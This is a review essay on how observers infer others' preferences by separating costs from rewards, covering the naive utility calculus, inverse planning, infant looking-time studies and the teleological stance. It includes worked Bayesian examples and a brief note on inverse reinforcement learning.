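# How human observers separate costs from rewards when inferring others' preferences

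## Why a choice does not by itself show what someone wants

Preference inference, or working out what people want from what they do, is difficult because people's choices depend on how hard things are to get as well as how much they like them. *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (Liu, 2020) gives the example of someone who takes an apple within easy reach and leaves a banana on the other side of the room. This person may prefer bananas, but not enough to cross the room for one. They may like both equally and have taken the apple because it was easier to get, or they may prefer apples. An observer who saw only this choice could not tell which explanation was correct.

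### Reward, cost and utility

Researchers describe such cases with a small set of terms. The *reward* of an outcome is how much it is worth to the agent (the person, puppet or cartoon shape that the observer is watching), leaving aside what it takes to get it. The *cost* is what an action takes from the agent, such as effort, time or risk. *Utility* is reward minus cost. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I’d do anything for a cookie (but I won’t do that)*, write it as

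U(a, s) = R(s) − C(a)

where s is the state the agent ends up in (having a banana, say) and a is the action that gets it there. The working assumption is that the agent takes whichever option has the highest utility, and stays put if every option comes out below zero.

A *preference* is an ordering of options by reward alone. Someone who prefers bananas can therefore still eat an apple if the apple is easier to get. The choice has to match the preference only when the costs are equal.

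A *constraint* is anything that makes an option costly or impossible for the agent, such as a high shelf or a locked box. An impossible option has unlimited cost, so no reward could make it worth trying. It is therefore not part of the *choice set*, the options the agent could have taken. *Competence* is how easily a given agent can perform an action. As Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out, a high wall is harder for everyone to jump than a low one, but the same wall has a higher cost for people who find jumping harder. This is a problem for observers, who can see the wall but usually can't see how hard the agent finds it to jump.

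### Two explanations for one skipped option

Suppose Ann and Ben each have an apple close by, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, so its utility is 2. Each also has a banana on the far side of a barrier.

| | Reward of banana | Cost of banana | Utility of banana | Utility with the barrier gone (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Ann loves bananas but climbs poorly, while Ben climbs well enough but doesn't much care for bananas. For both of them, the apple has a utility of 2 and the banana has a utility of −1, so both take the apple. An observer who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand has no reason to favour either after seeing the choice. Taking the apple away wouldn't help, because the banana's utility is below zero for both of them and both would go without.

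Removing the barrier helps an observer distinguish Ann from Ben. Ann now gets 8 from the banana and switches to it, as she would have done once the climb cost her less than 6. Ben gets only 1 from the banana, which is less than the 2 he gets from the apple, so he would keep the apple however low the barrier was. An observer who has picked the wrong explanation will therefore predict the wrong behaviour when circumstances change. That observer will also help badly, leaving Ann with her apple when she would much rather be handed the banana.

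A line of algebra shows how much the original choice did reveal. Taking the apple over the banana means that the apple had the higher utility, and rearranging gives

R(banana) − R(apple) < C(banana) − C(apple)

If the costs are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the banana must be worth less to the agent than the apple. If the banana costs much more to get, the right-hand side is large, and the banana could be worth less, the same or a good deal more. If the way is completely blocked, the choice rules out nothing at all. (Removing a barrier is not quite the same as making the costs equal. The apple in the example still costs 1 when the banana is free, so an agent who valued the banana at 2.5 would switch to it while still preferring apples. The clean test is a choice at equal cost.)

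Pursuing an option is ambiguous too. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues imagine a girl called Sally who jumps over a wall to get a cookie, either because she is very fond of cookies or because she can jump the wall easily. However, *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent who accepts a high cost must have expected a high reward, whereas one who declines a high cost might have expected almost any reward. Passing something up is informative mainly when the cost of getting it would have been low, because then the reward must have been small.

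### What an observer might conclude

An observer who sees an agent take the easy option might conclude that the agent prefers what it took or that it prefers what it skipped. A more cautious observer would conclude that the choice is weak evidence for either preference.

Taking a choice at face value is often sensible. Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016), in *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, told three- and four-year-olds about an agent who took a worse toy instead of a better one. These children were more likely than children who heard that the agent had taken neither toy to think that the agent preferred the worse one. So children can treat a single action as evidence of a preference, even when they think the other toy is nicer. But when a constraint could also explain the choice, the choice no longer supports the face-value conclusion, though that conclusion may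 still be true (Ben may really prefer apples).

To suspend judgement, an observer needs only to notice that the constraint could explain the choice. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *How barriers become invisible*, describe a choice from limited options as "incomplete information" about a person, since it might reflect what the person wants or just the lack of options. They add that even when an agent could have made the effort to get the other toy and didn't, it may like both toys equally and have taken the one that took less effort.

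A barrier can explain why an agent skipped something it wanted, but it gives an observer no reason to think the agent wanted it. To conclude that the agent prefers the skipped option, the observer needs other evidence. In 2014 experiments, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues gave five- and six-year-olds that evidence by showing them two choices. When a banana and a slice of watermelon were both on a short box, a puppet named Ernie took the banana. When the banana was on a tall box that Ernie found tiring to climb, he took the watermelon. Ernie chose each treat once, but only his choice when both were equally easy to reach shows that he prefers the banana. A child who saw only the later choice would have reason to suspend judgement, but not to conclude that Ernie prefers the banana. An experiment in which children suspend judgement is therefore weak evidence that they can infer that someone wanted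 what they left behind.

### How researchers measure the inference

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers time how long they look. In a typical *looking-time* study, the infant watches one event several times, often until its interest fades, and then sees two new events. For example, the infant might first watch an agent jump over a barrier to reach a goal. The researcher then removes the barrier, and the agent either goes straight to the goal or jumps as before. The straight path is less familiar, but the jump is now unnecessary. If infants look longer at the jump, researchers take this as a sign that they expected the agent to be efficient. To study preference, a researcher can put two goals in the open and show the agent going to one or the other. Longer looking at one choice suggests that the infant expected the other.

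Researchers disagree about how far to trust this method. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, covering expectations about both objects and agents. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. This is a small effect (0.29 standard deviations), and one of two statistical checks suggested that publication bias had inflated it. Sceptics have long suspected that infants are merely reacting to visual novelty. Kunin and colleagues measured that reaction in the same studies and found it to be about as large. But infants who had grown more bored with the opening event reacted more strongly to visual novelty and no more strongly to unexpected events, which is hard to explain if a single process causes both reactions.

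Even defenders of the violation-of-expectation method insist on controls. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes an experiment in which infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand let go of a box in midair and the box stayed there. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box, so the box's position alone could not have caused it. Paulus (2022) answers the question in his title, *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, with "Not anymore", because he thinks the method needs too many questionable assumptions. On balance, a well-controlled difference in looking is evidence about a group of infants. Equal looking is much harder to interpret, because infants who expected nothing and infants who weren't following the story would produce the same result.

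With older children and adults, researchers can simply ask. In a *forced choice*, the participant must name which of two things the agent likes more. Participants who infer no preference have to guess, so as a group they should split about 50–50. In the control version of the Ernie study, where the two treats were always equally hard to reach, 7 of 16 children named the treat the researchers had designated as the answer, about what guessing would give. A *direct question* asks whether the agent likes the thing it took more than the thing it didn't, yes or no. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2023), in *Emphasizing others’ persistence can promote unwarranted social inferences in children and adults*, asked this about a small girl who took a ball from a low shelf when a more colourful one was out of her reach. Participants who infer no preference can answer "no" to this question, so the baseline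 for "yes" answers is 0%.

If everyone in a study reached the same conclusion and answered without slips, the results would look like this:

| Conclusion | Forced choice: share naming the option taken | Direct question: share answering yes | Looking time once both options are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers what it took | 100% | 100% | Longer if the agent switches |
| Choice reveals little | About 50% | 0% | No difference |
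| Agent prefers what it skipped | 0% | 0% | Longer if the agent makes the same choice again |

Real groups include people with different views and people with none, so the percentages need careful interpretation. Suppose that 40% of participants think the agent prefers what it took and the rest have no idea. The direct question gives 40%, but the forced choice gives 70%, because half of the guessers pick the same answer. A reader comparing the two figures might think they came from quite different people. A forced-choice result of 50% could mean that everyone guessed, but it could also mean that half the group was sure of one answer and half was sure of the other.

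Amemiya and colleagues moved to the direct question partly for this reason, and partly because a forced choice implies that one of the toys must be the favourite. But a child who answers "no" to the direct question may mean either that they can't tell which toy the agent prefers or that the agent prefers the one it skipped. In their 2024 study they also asked children why, and counted an answer as correct only if the child declined to infer a preference and mentioned the constraint. This standard is stricter than either question alone, which lowers the scores.

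### The same problem for a machine

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that estimate a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the inverse problem to Russell in 1998 and to Ng and Russell in 2000. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the problem is ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a household robot that had watched Ann eat apples all week could fit its records perfectly with Ben's reward function, and would go on bringing her apples.

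The terminology can obscure this. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that "reward function" in artificial intelligence sometimes means what they call utility, with the costs already subtracted. "Cost function" can also mislead, because *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) uses it to mean the reverse of a reward function, with low numbers marking desirable behaviour. A machine that learns only the net figure will store −1 for the banana in both cases, and it can't predict from that number what will happen when the barrier is removed.

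### Three views of what observers do

People often face this ambiguity, and psychologists disagree about how they deal with it. In 2016, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed that observers use a *naive utility calculus*, in which they assume from infancy that agents maximise reward minus cost, and infer both from agents' actions. Another view is that observers, or at least infants, use simpler rules, such as that agents take efficient routes to their goals and that an agent who keeps choosing something likes it. A more pessimistic view, from social psychology, is that observers often read constrained behaviour as a sign of what the person is like or wants, even when the situation explains it. Psychologists call this tendency *correspondence bias*.

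The utility calculus and the simpler rules differ on whether observers treat cost and reward as separate quantities and weigh one against the other, which they would have to do to tell Ann from Ben. The pessimistic view is mainly about how often people who can allow for a constraint actually do so, and what makes them stop.

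## The view that observers invert a model of an agent weighing costs and rewards

The naive utility calculus is a theory of how observers think other people choose, so it could be correct even if people don't choose that way. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare it with intuitive physics, which oversimplifies how objects move but works well enough for everyday life. They accept that utility theory fails to predict what people do in many economic settings. A study could refute the naive utility calculus by showing that observers don't expect others to weigh costs against rewards, but not by showing that shoppers, for example, choose inconsistently.

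### What observers assume about agents

On this view, an observer has a model of how an agent's wants lead to actions. In this model, the agent compares the utilities of whole plans, such as fetching a chair and climbing on it to reach a jar, by adding up the rewards and costs of every step.

Rewards vary between people, as competence does, but some aspects of costs and rewards are common to everyone. A long walk is more tiring than a short one, and two cookies are better than one. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that observers account for what they know of these common aspects and attribute the rest to the individual. If almost anyone would cross a room for a cookie and Ann stays in her chair, an observer may infer that she wants the cookie less than most people would or finds it harder to cross the room.

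Agents also have to estimate their costs and rewards in advance, and their estimates can be wrong. Someone who has never tasted a rambutan can only guess how good it will be, and may regret picking one. An observer who knows this should treat a newcomer's choice as weaker evidence of a lasting preference than the choice of someone who has eaten rambutans for years.

Actions can also be rewarding, and outcomes can be costly. A hill walker, for example, may enjoy the climb and care little about the view. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues allow for this, but they propose that observers start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other possibilities only when that assumption can't explain the behaviour. The theory needs this default because otherwise an observer could explain any detour by supposing that the agent liked making it, and no action would look inefficient.

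### How observers work backwards

An observer who can predict actions from costs and rewards can also reason from actions back to the costs and rewards that might have produced them. Psychologists call this *inverse planning*, and they describe it with Bayes' rule:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C)

R and C stand for one possible set of rewards and costs, and A for what the agent did. P(R, C) is the *prior*, which is how probable the observer thought those rewards and costs were before seeing the action. For example, most observers will expect people to like sweets and dislike wasting time. P(A | R, C) is the *likelihood*, which is how probable the action would be if the agent had those rewards and costs. The observer multiplies the two for each set they consider, then scales the results to add up to 1 (the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"). The result is the *posterior*, which is what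 the observer should believe after seeing the action.

To work out the likelihood, the observer needs some idea of how reliably agents pick their best option. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume that agents' estimates of utility are noisy, so that

P(plan) ∝ exp(U(plan) / κ)

where κ (kappa) is the amount of noise. When κ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best option, and when κ is very large, it chooses almost at random. Suppose κ is 1 and there are two options. If they are equally good, the agent takes each of them half the time. If one is better by 2 units, the agent takes it 88% of the time, and if it is better by 5, 99% of the time. Noise makes observers more forgiving. If they thought that agents never slipped, a single odd choice could rule out an explanation for good.

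### A worked example

In the 2014 experiment, Ernie took the banana when both treats were on the low box, and the watermelon when the banana was on the high one. Suppose an observer considers three explanations. Ernie may prefer the banana (a reward of 4, against 2 for the watermelon), he may prefer the watermelon (2 against 4), or he may like them equally (3 each). The observer initially considers these equally likely, knows that climbing the high box adds 3 to Ernie's cost, and assumes κ is 1.

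When both treats are on the low box, the costs are equal and only the rewards matter. When the banana is on the high box, its utility drops by 3. Even if Ernie prefers the banana, its utility is now 1 lower than the watermelon's, so he should usually take the watermelon.

| Explanation | Chance of taking the banana when both are low | Chance of taking the watermelon when the banana is high | The two multiplied | Posterior |
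|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers banana | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 52% |
| Likes both equally | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 38% |
| Prefers watermelon | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 10% |

The observer should conclude that Ernie probably prefers the banana, but without much confidence. The children in the experiment had stronger evidence, because Jara-Ettinger and colleagues told them that Ernie "always" made these choices. If he had made each choice three times, the probability that he prefers the banana would be 71%.

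An observer who ignores the cost of climbing will instead conclude that Ernie probably likes both treats equally, because he chose each one once. The next table shows how the conclusion depends on what the observer believes about the high box.

| Extra cost of the high box | Prefers banana | Likes both equally | Prefers watermelon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cost ignored) | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| 1 | 33% | 51% | 16% |
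| 3 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Unlimited (banana out of reach) | 59% | 33% | 8% |

The bottom row also shows what the observer would believe after seeing only the first choice. If Ernie can't reach the banana, he will take the watermelon whatever he prefers, so watching him do it doesn't change the observer's beliefs.

In every other row, the second choice makes a preference for the banana less likely than it was after the first. Knowing about the climb only stops the later choice from cancelling the earlier one. An observer who saw only the later choice, and knew that the climb cost 3, would put the chances at 27% for preferring the banana, 36% for liking both equally and 37% for preferring the watermelon, all close to the one in three that each started with.

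An observer can therefore reason correctly and still get Ernie's preference wrong by misjudging his costs. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes assume that others' costs are like their own, and so mistake someone who found it hard to help for someone who didn't want to. A good climber who watched Ernie might think that the high box cost him only 1, and conclude that he probably likes both treats equally.

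An observer who is unsure of the cost can use the same equation to learn about both the cost and Ernie's preferences. Suppose the observer thinks the high box is equally likely to cost Ernie an extra 3 or nothing extra. After both choices, the probability that it costs him an extra 3 rises from 50% to 73%, because Ernie's switch is easier to explain if the banana was harder to get. The probability that he prefers the banana is now 44%, which is between the figures for the two costs.

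### What accepting and refusing a cost reveal

If agents maximise utility, an observer can use a known cost to put a bound on a reward. Suppose an agent can either accept a cost c to get a reward R or do nothing, which has a utility of zero. If the agent accepts the cost, R − c must be above zero, so c is a lower bound on R. If the agent refuses, R is less than c, so c is an upper bound. If the way is blocked, c is infinite, and the observer learns only that R is finite.

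Observers learn the most about how much an agent values an outcome when the agent accepts a high cost for it or refuses a low one. If rewards can be anything from 0 to 10, an agent who accepts a cost of 9 must value the outcome at between 9 and 10, and one who refuses a cost of 1 must value it at less than 1. Observers can also combine bounds. An agent who accepts a cost of 5 for something but refuses a cost of 7 values it at between 5 and 7.

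When the agent has an alternative, the observer has to compare the utilities of the two options. Ann and Ben both took an apple, which had a reward of 3 and a utility of 2, and left the banana. The banana cost Ann 9, so its reward could have been as high as 11 for her. It cost Ben 2, so its reward could have been at most 4 for him. An observer who knows these costs can see that Ann might love bananas and that Ben can't like them much more than apples. If the apples were taken away, Ben would still leave the banana, which would show that its reward is less than 2 for him and that he prefers apples. Ann would leave hers too, but this would only lower the upper bound on its reward to 9.

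Observers who know the rewards can use the same reasoning to infer the costs. If someone passes up a treat they love, they must have found it very hard to get, but if they barely like the treat, they may have found it hard or easy to get.

Noise makes these bounds approximate. If κ is 1, an agent will still accept a cost of 5 for a reward of 4 about 27% of the time. So rewards slightly beyond the bound remain possible, but rewards far beyond it are very unlikely.

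### Tests with adults

To test accounts like this, researchers compare a model's predictions with people's ratings. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 adults short animations of an "alien", drawn as a dot, moving through a simple maze towards one of three goals. Goal A was at the top right, goal B was at the bottom right, and goal C varied in position. A wall rose from the bottom edge between the alien and the goals on the right, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

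Participants considered the route that the alien did not take. When the wall was solid and the alien went round it, they thought A and B were about equally likely to be its goal, because this was the shortest way to both. When the alien took the same path past a wall with a gap, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B. An alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with three inverse planning models. In all three, each step has a cost that depends on its length, and the alien usually takes a low-cost route to its goal. The models differ in whether the alien has one fixed goal, may change its goal, or may stop somewhere on the way. They also tested a simple rule that uses only the alien's latest movement and selects whichever goal the alien was heading towards.

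In a further experiment, 16 adults saw a whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In another, 23 adults saw one to four example paths and predicted which way the alien would go from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match. Baker and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it.

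| Model | Judging the goal partway | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model, and the two made similar predictions on most trials. The rule's largest errors all came from mazes with a gap in the wall, at two late points where the alien's latest steps often fitted A and B equally well. People remembered whether the alien had gone around the wall or through the gap, which the rule couldn't take into account. These few trials are better evidence for inverse planning than the correlation of 0.97, because the two explanations predict different judgments there.

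No single planning model matched people best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues think this is because people worked out from the animations what sort of goals the aliens had. To check, they calculated how well each model explained the aliens' movements, without using people's judgements. In each experiment, the model that explained the movements best also matched people's judgements best.

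These experiments tested only part of the naive utility calculus. The researchers gave the models the cost of each step, so the models inferred only the goal. The aliens also never had to decide whether a goal was worth the trip.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) added preferences and beliefs in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Adults watched a student look for lunch on a campus with three kinds of food truck but only two places for them to park, one of which was out of sight behind a building. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers tend to conclude that the student most wanted the Mexican truck, which isn't on campus. The bounds explain why. The student walked further than necessary to get Korean food,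 so must have hoped for something better, and then turned down Lebanese food when it was close by. Observers infer this preference for an unavailable option from the walk, since the truck's absence alone is no evidence of what the student wanted.

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) had participants rank 47 choices made by other people according to how strongly each one suggested that the person preferred a particular item. This is a demanding test because a model has to predict the strength of the evidence as well as its direction. For example, the noisy choice rule implies that picking an item from four options is stronger evidence than picking it from two, since someone with no preference would pick it a quarter of the time instead of half. Participants' rankings agreed with the predictions of a model that reasoned backwards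 from choices to preferences.

A model might be able to infer preferences without representing the chooser, by learning which features of a decision usually go with a preference. *Evaluating computational models of preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) compared a model that combined such features directly with one that inverted a model of how people decide, and the results favoured the second.

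The most direct test of the naive utility calculus is to ask people about costs and rewards together. In an experiment by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, adults saw an agent cross many maps, with different routes and layouts. In one example, the map had blue and pink terrain, and the agent could pick up an orange package, a white package or neither on the way. The observer doesn't know how hard either terrain is for the agent or how much it values either package, and has to estimate all four from the agent's route. Here, the model estimated that the agent found the blue terrain easier to cross and valued the white package more.

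In this kind of task, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that a model inferring costs and rewards jointly matched people's judgements better than simpler models that inferred only goals. Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum (2020) extended the model in *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding*. The extended model distinguishes an agent's desires from its goals and intentions, so it can handle scenes with several objects and several episodes of action, and it accurately predicted the costs and rewards that people inferred. This supports the theory more strongly than the maze results do, because participants had to separate costs from rewards themselves.

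### A model of choice fitted to children's judgements

*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) takes a model that economists use to predict which cars or telephone services people will buy and applies it to children. The model uses the same noisy choice rule, with κ set to 1, but has no separate cost. The utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its features. Constraints matter only through the choice set, because the model compares what the agent took with what else was available.

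One of their tests used an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman with three- and four-year-olds. A puppet called Squirrel took five red discs from a box of toys. Depending on the group the child was in, discs made up all of the toys in the box, half of them or only 18%. The experimenter then put out a disc, a toy flower and a toy the children hadn't seen among Squirrel's options, and asked the child to give Squirrel the one he liked. Children picked the disc 48% of the time when the box had held only discs, 65% when half the toys were discs and 84% when 18% were.

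The model explains this pattern by calculating how likely Squirrel's choices would have been if he had no preference. When the box held only discs, he was certain to take five discs, so his choices are no evidence of a preference. When half the objects were discs, he would have taken five in a row about 1 time in 32, and when 18% were discs, only about 1 time in 5,000. The rarer the discs, the stronger the evidence that he preferred them. *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, an earlier version of this work by Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.93 between the model's predictions and the children's choices.

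The model's predictions were less accurate when the box held only discs. It predicted that children would guess, and so pick the disc a third of the time, but they picked it almost half the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, or some children may have read a forced choice as a preference. Lucas and colleagues suggest instead that children thought Squirrel was free to leave the toys alone, in which case taking a disc would show that he liked it. When they added an unseen alternative to the model, the correlation rose to 0.95. They made this change after seeing the results, but their explanation can be tested, because children should stop favouring the disc if they learn that Squirrel has to take something.

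The model also implies that children can learn how strong a preference is. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, which Lucas and colleagues describe, 31 children of about four watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C in all 5 trials and toy B over toy C in 7 out of 10. The puppet had picked B more often in total, but 86% of the children said that it preferred A to B. This rules out the idea that they were simply counting choices, but not the almost equally simple idea that they compared how consistently the puppet chose each toy.

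Lucas and colleagues also tried to explain how children come to understand that tastes differ. Repacholi and Gopnik had shown infants an adult who enjoyed raw broccoli and was disgusted by crackers, and who then asked for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers and 69% of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas and colleagues showed that a learner could make this shift just by seeing more choices. A learner with little evidence can reasonably assume that everyone likes the same things, because this theory is simpler and family members often have similar tastes. As the learner sees more small but reliable differences, the theory that people have their own preferences becomes more probable.

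However, when the simulated learner started with equal probabilities for the two theories, it first became more likely to offer crackers and only later less likely. Repacholi and Gopnik's results showed no sign of this initial increase. The simulation came closer to the infants' behaviour when Lucas and colleagues gave the simpler theory a prior probability of 90%. Infants may well start with such a strong expectation, but the only reason to choose that figure was that it improved the match.

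### What a good fit leaves open

These models show which conclusions would be reasonable given the evidence, but not what steps people take to reach them. Accepting the models therefore doesn't require believing that a four-year-old multiplies probabilities. Lucas and colleagues say that their own work doesn't commit them to any particular procedure.

Baker and colleagues also leave open whether observers apply a general theory that agents act rationally or imagine themselves in the agent's place. In the second case, observers would work out what they themselves would do, then adjust the imagined goal until it produced the behaviour they saw. The maze models are compatible with both accounts. The researchers suggest testing whether the way observers plan their own routes predicts how they interpret other people's. The answer would matter for judgements about skipped options, because observers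 who imagine themselves in Ernie's place might assume he can climb as well as they can.

Averaging ratings can hide differences between people, just as averaging forced choices can. Baker and colleagues fitted their models to ratings averaged over all participants, so a model could match the average closely without describing how any one participant thought.

The models' settings are also hard to interpret. In the maze studies, the best-fitting noise level was ten times higher in one experiment than in another. This is partly understandable, because the researchers had told participants in the noisier experiment that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. The models also fitted well over a range of settings. But a researcher who can adjust the noise and the priors can account for many errors by saying that the observer had unusual expectations. To test whether observers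 subtract costs from rewards, researchers need to measure what observers think the costs are, or set those costs clearly in advance.

They also need cases where simpler methods give different answers, which Ernie's choices don't provide. A child could correctly name the banana just from Ernie's choice when both treats were equally easy to reach, without estimating any costs or rewards.

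## The view that observers use simpler rules about efficient action and repeated choice

A child who goes only by Ernie's first choice is following a simple rule. Research on infants gives some evidence that observers start with such rules, including one about how agents reach their goals and another about which goal they keep choosing. An infant who used both rules could pass many of the standard tests without subtracting costs from rewards.

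### The teleological stance

In the 1990s, the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants take a *teleological stance*, which means that they explain an action by the state it leads to. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) illustrates this with two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a place, while "It wanted to be on the other side" also attributes a desire to the chicken. Csibra and Gergely argue that infants begin with explanations of the first kind.

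On this account, the observer applies what Csibra and Gergely call the *principle of rational action*, checking whether an action is the most efficient way to reach its end state in the physical situation. If it is, the observer treats the end state as the agent's goal. Otherwise, the observer has no explanation for the action and no particular expectation about what the agent will do next. An agent either has a goal or doesn't, so the observer never has to work out how much the agent wants something.

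The best-known evidence comes from *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995). Infants watched an animation of a small circle repeatedly jumping over a rectangle to reach a large circle. After the rectangle was removed, they looked longer at the needless jump than at a straight approach. Another group had first watched the same jumps with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants looked equally long at the two test events, so the jump wasn't simply more interesting to watch. Csibra and Gergely report that nine-month-olds also expect the straight path, and *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2016) extends the claim to even younger infants.

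Premack and Premack interpreted the barrier data differently. They thought infants expect an agent to change its actions "appropriately" when the situation changes. Gergely and Csibra (1997) replied in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* that this was a less precise version of their own account. They have a point, since an observer needs some standard for what counts as appropriate, and efficiency provides one.

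The naive utility calculus also predicts the result. If s is the state of having reached the large circle, the two options have these utilities:

U(straight) = R(s) − C(straight)

U(jump) = R(s) − C(jump)

The reward is the same for both paths, so it cancels out when the observer compares them. The straight path is better because it costs less, however large the small circle's reward is. A study with one goal and two ways of reaching it can't show whether an infant who expects the straight path worked out both utilities or only compared the costs.

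### Inferring things that are out of sight

If the action, goal and situation have to fit together, an observer who can see two of them should be able to infer the third. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, tested this with 9- and 12-month-olds. Gergely (2003), in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, describes the animations. In one, a large ball followed a small ball, which slipped through a gap. The large ball, too big for the gap, went round, and then both were out of sight. When the researchers revealed the rest of the scene, the small ball came to a stop. The 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball went straight past the small one than if it changed course and caught it. They had apparently inferred that the large ball was chasing the small one without seeing the chase succeed. Wagner and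 Carey (2005), in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, also concluded that infants of this age can infer the rational ending of an action.

In the other animation, a small circle jumped on its way to a large circle, but a screen hid whatever was beneath the jump. When the screen lifted, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing there than if there was an obstacle. The 9-month-olds failed both tests.

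When infants inferred the hidden obstacle, they inferred a constraint from behaviour, which is part of what an observer of Ann and her banana has to do. But the obstacle explained the circle's path to a goal it reached. Ann never sets off for the banana, so she makes no odd movement for an obstacle to explain. An observer who had only the principle of rational action could conclude that her goal was the apple, and would have no reason to wonder about the banana.

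An even simpler rule, that agents take the shortest path, could explain most of these results. Csibra and Gergely tested this rule in a study presented as a conference poster in 1998. Twelve-month-olds watched a rectangle wriggle through a gap in a wall to reach a circle. Sometimes the gap was so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through. The researchers then showed a wall with two gaps, a narrow one on the direct path and a wide one further away. Infants looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the narrow gap, which suggests that they expected it to take the longer but easier route.

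Infants in a control group had seen the rectangle squeeze through even when it could have gone round the wall, and they showed the opposite pattern. Gergely suggests they may have attributed a habit to this rectangle, or assumed it had a good reason they couldn't see.

The teleological stance therefore involves some notion of cost. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely propose that infants estimate effort from rough cues such as path length or the number of steps. These cues can mislead infants who know little about bodies. Southgate and colleagues found that infants sometimes expect a person to do something physically impossible because it looks efficient. Such an infant is wrong about the person's choice set, even if the principle that people act efficiently is sound.

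### Repeated choice

The second rule comes from experiments Amanda Woodward published in 1998. In the version Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) describe, infants repeatedly see a person reach for one of two toys and never the other, a bear. The toys then swap places. Infants look longer when the person reaches to the same place as before and takes the bear than when the person reaches for the original toy in its new place. They seem to have noticed which toy the person was after rather than where the hand went.

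Woodward argues that simpler factors, such as repeated contact between the hand and the toy, don't readily explain this. However, Ganglmayer (2019) describes a study in which 9- and 12-month-olds expected a fish to keep to its old path, and calls the conflicting findings a puzzle for theories that emphasise infants' understanding of goals.

Even the standard result may have little to do with preference as an ordering of rewards. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020), in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, suggest that infants might just note what the person is going for and ignore the other toy. Mikolaj Hernik reviews studies of infants from 3.5 to 12.5 months in which the effect disappeared when the agent at first had only one object to approach, or could see only one. This is some evidence against the suggestion, because the absence of an alternative shouldn't matter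 to infants who ignore it. But when the second object appears only at the test, it is also new to the infant, and that novelty could itself affect looking.

Infants can identify an agent's goal from efficient action as well as from choice. Csibra and Gergely cite studies in which infants saw an agent move efficiently towards an object, then used the inferred goal to predict which of two objects the agent would choose. When efficiency and choice suggest different goals, infants tend to rely on efficiency. Csibra and Gergely therefore treat both as evidence of the agent's goal. This account is more unified than a list of separate rules, but it still doesn't require infants to estimate how rewarding the goal is.

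### Learning from one's own actions

Woodward and others have proposed that infants come to understand actions by performing them. Once infants can reach for toys themselves, they know that a reach is directed at an object and apply this knowledge to other people. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) uses the term "narrow scope" for the view that six- and nine-month-olds attribute goals only to highly familiar actions such as grasping. Such infants would not need a general idea of cost, because they would learn about each kind of action separately.

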